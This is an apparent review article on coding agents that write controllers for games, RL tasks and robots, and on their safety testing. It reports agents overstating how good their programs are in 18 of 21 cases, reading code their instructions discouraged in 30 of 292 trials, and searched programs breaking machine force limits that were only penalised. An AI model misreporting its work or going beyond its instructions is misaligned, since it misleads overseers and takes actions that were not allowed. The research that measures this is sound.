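*Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) separates development from testing. A coding agent receives a description of a game, an interface and an empty file. It works until it decides to stop, and the final program then plays unseen games without help from the language model. One of the games is an unpublished dungeon game, so the models cannot have read about it during training.

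On 80 unseen dungeons, programs written by Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 39.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.9% for GPT-6 Astra. When a model wrote a program in one attempt, without testing it, the average success rate was at most 27%. In StarCraft II, Astra's three programs won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games against the strongest built-in opponent, which cheats, while Fable 5's programs lost every game. The spread among Astra's programs is comparable to the variation between RL seeds, so a single session is weak evidence about the method.

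The agents tested their final programs poorly. In 65 of 91 sessions on the dungeon game, the last test before stopping used only dungeons that the agent had already tried. In 18 of 21 cases, the agent's final claim about its program was higher than the program's exam result.

Huang and Xiao then paused some of the Fable 5 sessions and continued each one in two copies, one with the old validation dungeons and one with fresh ones. The copy with fresh dungeons produced the better program in all nine pairs that finished, by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Fresh dungeons had no clear effect with two other models. One already had a nearly perfect score, and several copies of the other never used the validation dungeons.

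### When the agent can read the simulator

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the simulators' source code and had it write control programs. The finished programs received the same observations as the RL agents and beat a standard RL algorithm on 15 of 16 tasks, usually after far fewer simulator steps.

In comparisons with programs written by AI coding agents, the learned agents may be the weak baseline. On DoorKey, a small grid puzzle, the learned agent DQN never succeeded in ten million steps, while DreamerV3, another learned agent, reached 80% success after 400,000 steps. The coding agent's program needed 1,789 steps. The programs did worse than stronger learned agents such as DreamerV3 on four of the 16 tasks, including both versions of a two-legged walking task.

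Reading the source code mattered less than the paper's title suggests. Without the code, the coding agent did worse on eight tasks, better on three and equally well on five, and most of the differences were small. In 30 of 292 trials on the dungeon game in Huang and Xiao's study, agents read code that their instructions discouraged them from reading, though this gave them no measurable advantage.

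When the coding agent had only recorded data to work with, its programs did well in mazes but poorly on tasks that need precise movement. They averaged 59.9 on simulated walking and running, where the best learned method averaged 80.6, and 17.4 on tasks with a robotic hand, where the best learned method averaged 34.8.

The programs were also brittle. One program avoided moving obstacles on a grid every time with a 7 × 7 view but failed every time with a 5 × 5 view, because it was written for the old data format. After one revision, it succeeded every time again. In a StarCraft battle between eight units and nine, shrinking the units' field of vision cut a program's win rate from 85% to 4%, and a revision lowered it slightly further.

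### Scripted or learned?

These programs are as explicit as scripts, but they are produced by a search, as learned agents are. A person can read in the code that a StarCraft unit retreats when an enemy comes within 2.8 map units, but no person chose that distance. Some programs are learned more directly. The flow-control script for the cylinder multiplies its sensor readings by a fitted list of weights. For a running robot, Zhang and colleagues' coding agent fitted a statistical model to 10,000 recorded steps and used the model as the controller.

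For a fair comparison, it makes sense to treat such a program as a learned agent by counting its simulator steps, repeating the search several times and testing the final program on fresh scenarios. If the program beats an RL agent, that supports code as a format and the coding agent as a search method, but it doesn't show that an engineer's original rule was good enough.

Overfitting is a particular risk because a coding agent can add a special case for every failure it finds. *Learning Beyond Gradients* acknowledges that programs can overfit to seeds, simulator details and gaps in the tests. *Learning and Transferring Closed-Loop Robot Software* (2026) raises the same concern about conditional branches in robot code. Testing on new scenarios exposes rules that fit particular seeds, but detecting a rule that exploits an error present in every simulated scenario requires a second simulator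 or a real machine.

Counting simulator steps also leaves out the cost of the language model. In the flow-control study, GPT-5.5 cost about $12 per task. In *Compiled Agency*, an average session on the dungeon game cost $15 with Astra and $73 with Fable 5. These amounts are small compared with an engineer's wages, but RL can be even cheaper when simulation is fast. The quadrotor agent, for example, trained in half an hour on one graphics processor. A coding agent saves the most when each simulation is slow and it needs fewer simulations than RL.

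Using a coding agent to strengthen a scripted baseline takes little enough effort that it could become common practice. Researchers can give the coding agent the existing script and the same sensors, objective, and number of simulator steps as the RL agent. The resulting improvement estimates the baseline slack, including gains from missing rules that a search over the script's numerical parameters would not find. This estimate is a lower bound, since another session or a better model might find more.

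### What safety tests have found

Most of these studies measure scores, wins or drag. The clearest exception is work on robot arms, where coding agents have progressed rapidly. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) reports that a coding agent with Claude Fable can write a controller for a standard block-pushing task without any human demonstrations.

*SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents also avoid obstacles. Each of the 32 simulated tasks includes an object that the robot must not touch, and a collision is recorded if that object moves more than a millimetre. Unlike the programs in *Compiled Agency*, the system in *SafeHarness* keeps using the language model while the robot moves.

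| Controller | Task completed | Obstacle not moved |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| Learned policy with a safety filter | 67.5% | 68.9% |
| Coding agent with explicit checks | 81.2% | 91.9% |

The coding agent alone hit the obstacle in about two thirds of the runs, although it was instructed not to and had mentioned the obstacle in its reasoning. Xu and colleagues then added separate code that draws a box around the obstacle and rejects any route through it, and a rule for gripping objects from the far side. Most of the safety gain therefore comes from a check outside the language model, much like a safety filter. The complete system also calls a learned policy to handle objects, so it is a hybrid. It still moves the obstacle in about one in twelve runs.

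*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi et al., 2026) compares a program found by a language-model search with a simple hand-written rule for rolling hot steel. The controller chooses how much to thin the steel on each pass, how long to wait and how fast to roll. On 81 test jobs, the program scored 60.9 and the rule 46.7. But the program exceeded the machine's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with four for the rule. The objective penalised these violations but did not forbid them, so the search could favour a program that broke limits but controlled temperature better. The counts are small, and Siboni and colleagues note that a better hand-written rule might narrow the gap in score.

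Zhang and colleagues report how many units die in StarCraft battles, which is a rough measure of avoidable damage. On average, the programs lost 35% of their units and the RL agents lost 84%. Much of this difference comes from two maps where the RL agents lost almost every battle. In the battle of eight against nine, however, the RL agents won more often than the programs (95% against 85%) but lost more of their units (86% against 54%), which a ranking by wins alone would not show.

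### Is readable code easier to verify?

One clear advantage of code over a large neural network is that software can often prove facts about it. Siboni and colleagues combined tests with Z3, a program that checks logical statements, and proved key safety properties for all 174 of their controllers. The audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller.

These proofs cover the controller's commands, not the resulting force and torque, so they are compatible with the 13 violations. They also did not rule out another failure, in which the best controller stalled under unfamiliar conditions and never finished rolling the steel. Siboni and colleagues conclude that the specification must also require progress, for much the same reason that a safety benchmark needs to penalise a parked robot.

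*MAGS* (2026) applies formal proof more generally to programs written by coding agents. People approve the safety requirements, and the system then translates each program into a language that a computer can check. All 220 test programs ended up with a proven safety guarantee, but some still failed independent tests because the formal description did not fully capture the intended behaviour.

For robots, the description also has to cover perception. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that robot programs usually accept the positions reported by their vision software without checking them. A proof that an arm stays ten centimetres from an obstacle is of little use if the reported position of the obstacle is wrong. Reading the code is also of limited use. The channel-flow formula fits on one line, but nobody can tell from it how a turbulent flow will respond, and the Ant program's next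 move depends on simulations it runs at that moment.

Simple safeguards can limit the damage from faulty code. The system in *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) restricts the size of every robot movement, returns to the last working controller if new code doesn't load, and commands no movement if the program crashes. Holding still is a sensible fallback for a robot arm on a table, but a car at motorway speed or a drone in the air needs a backup manoeuvre, which someone has to write and test separately.
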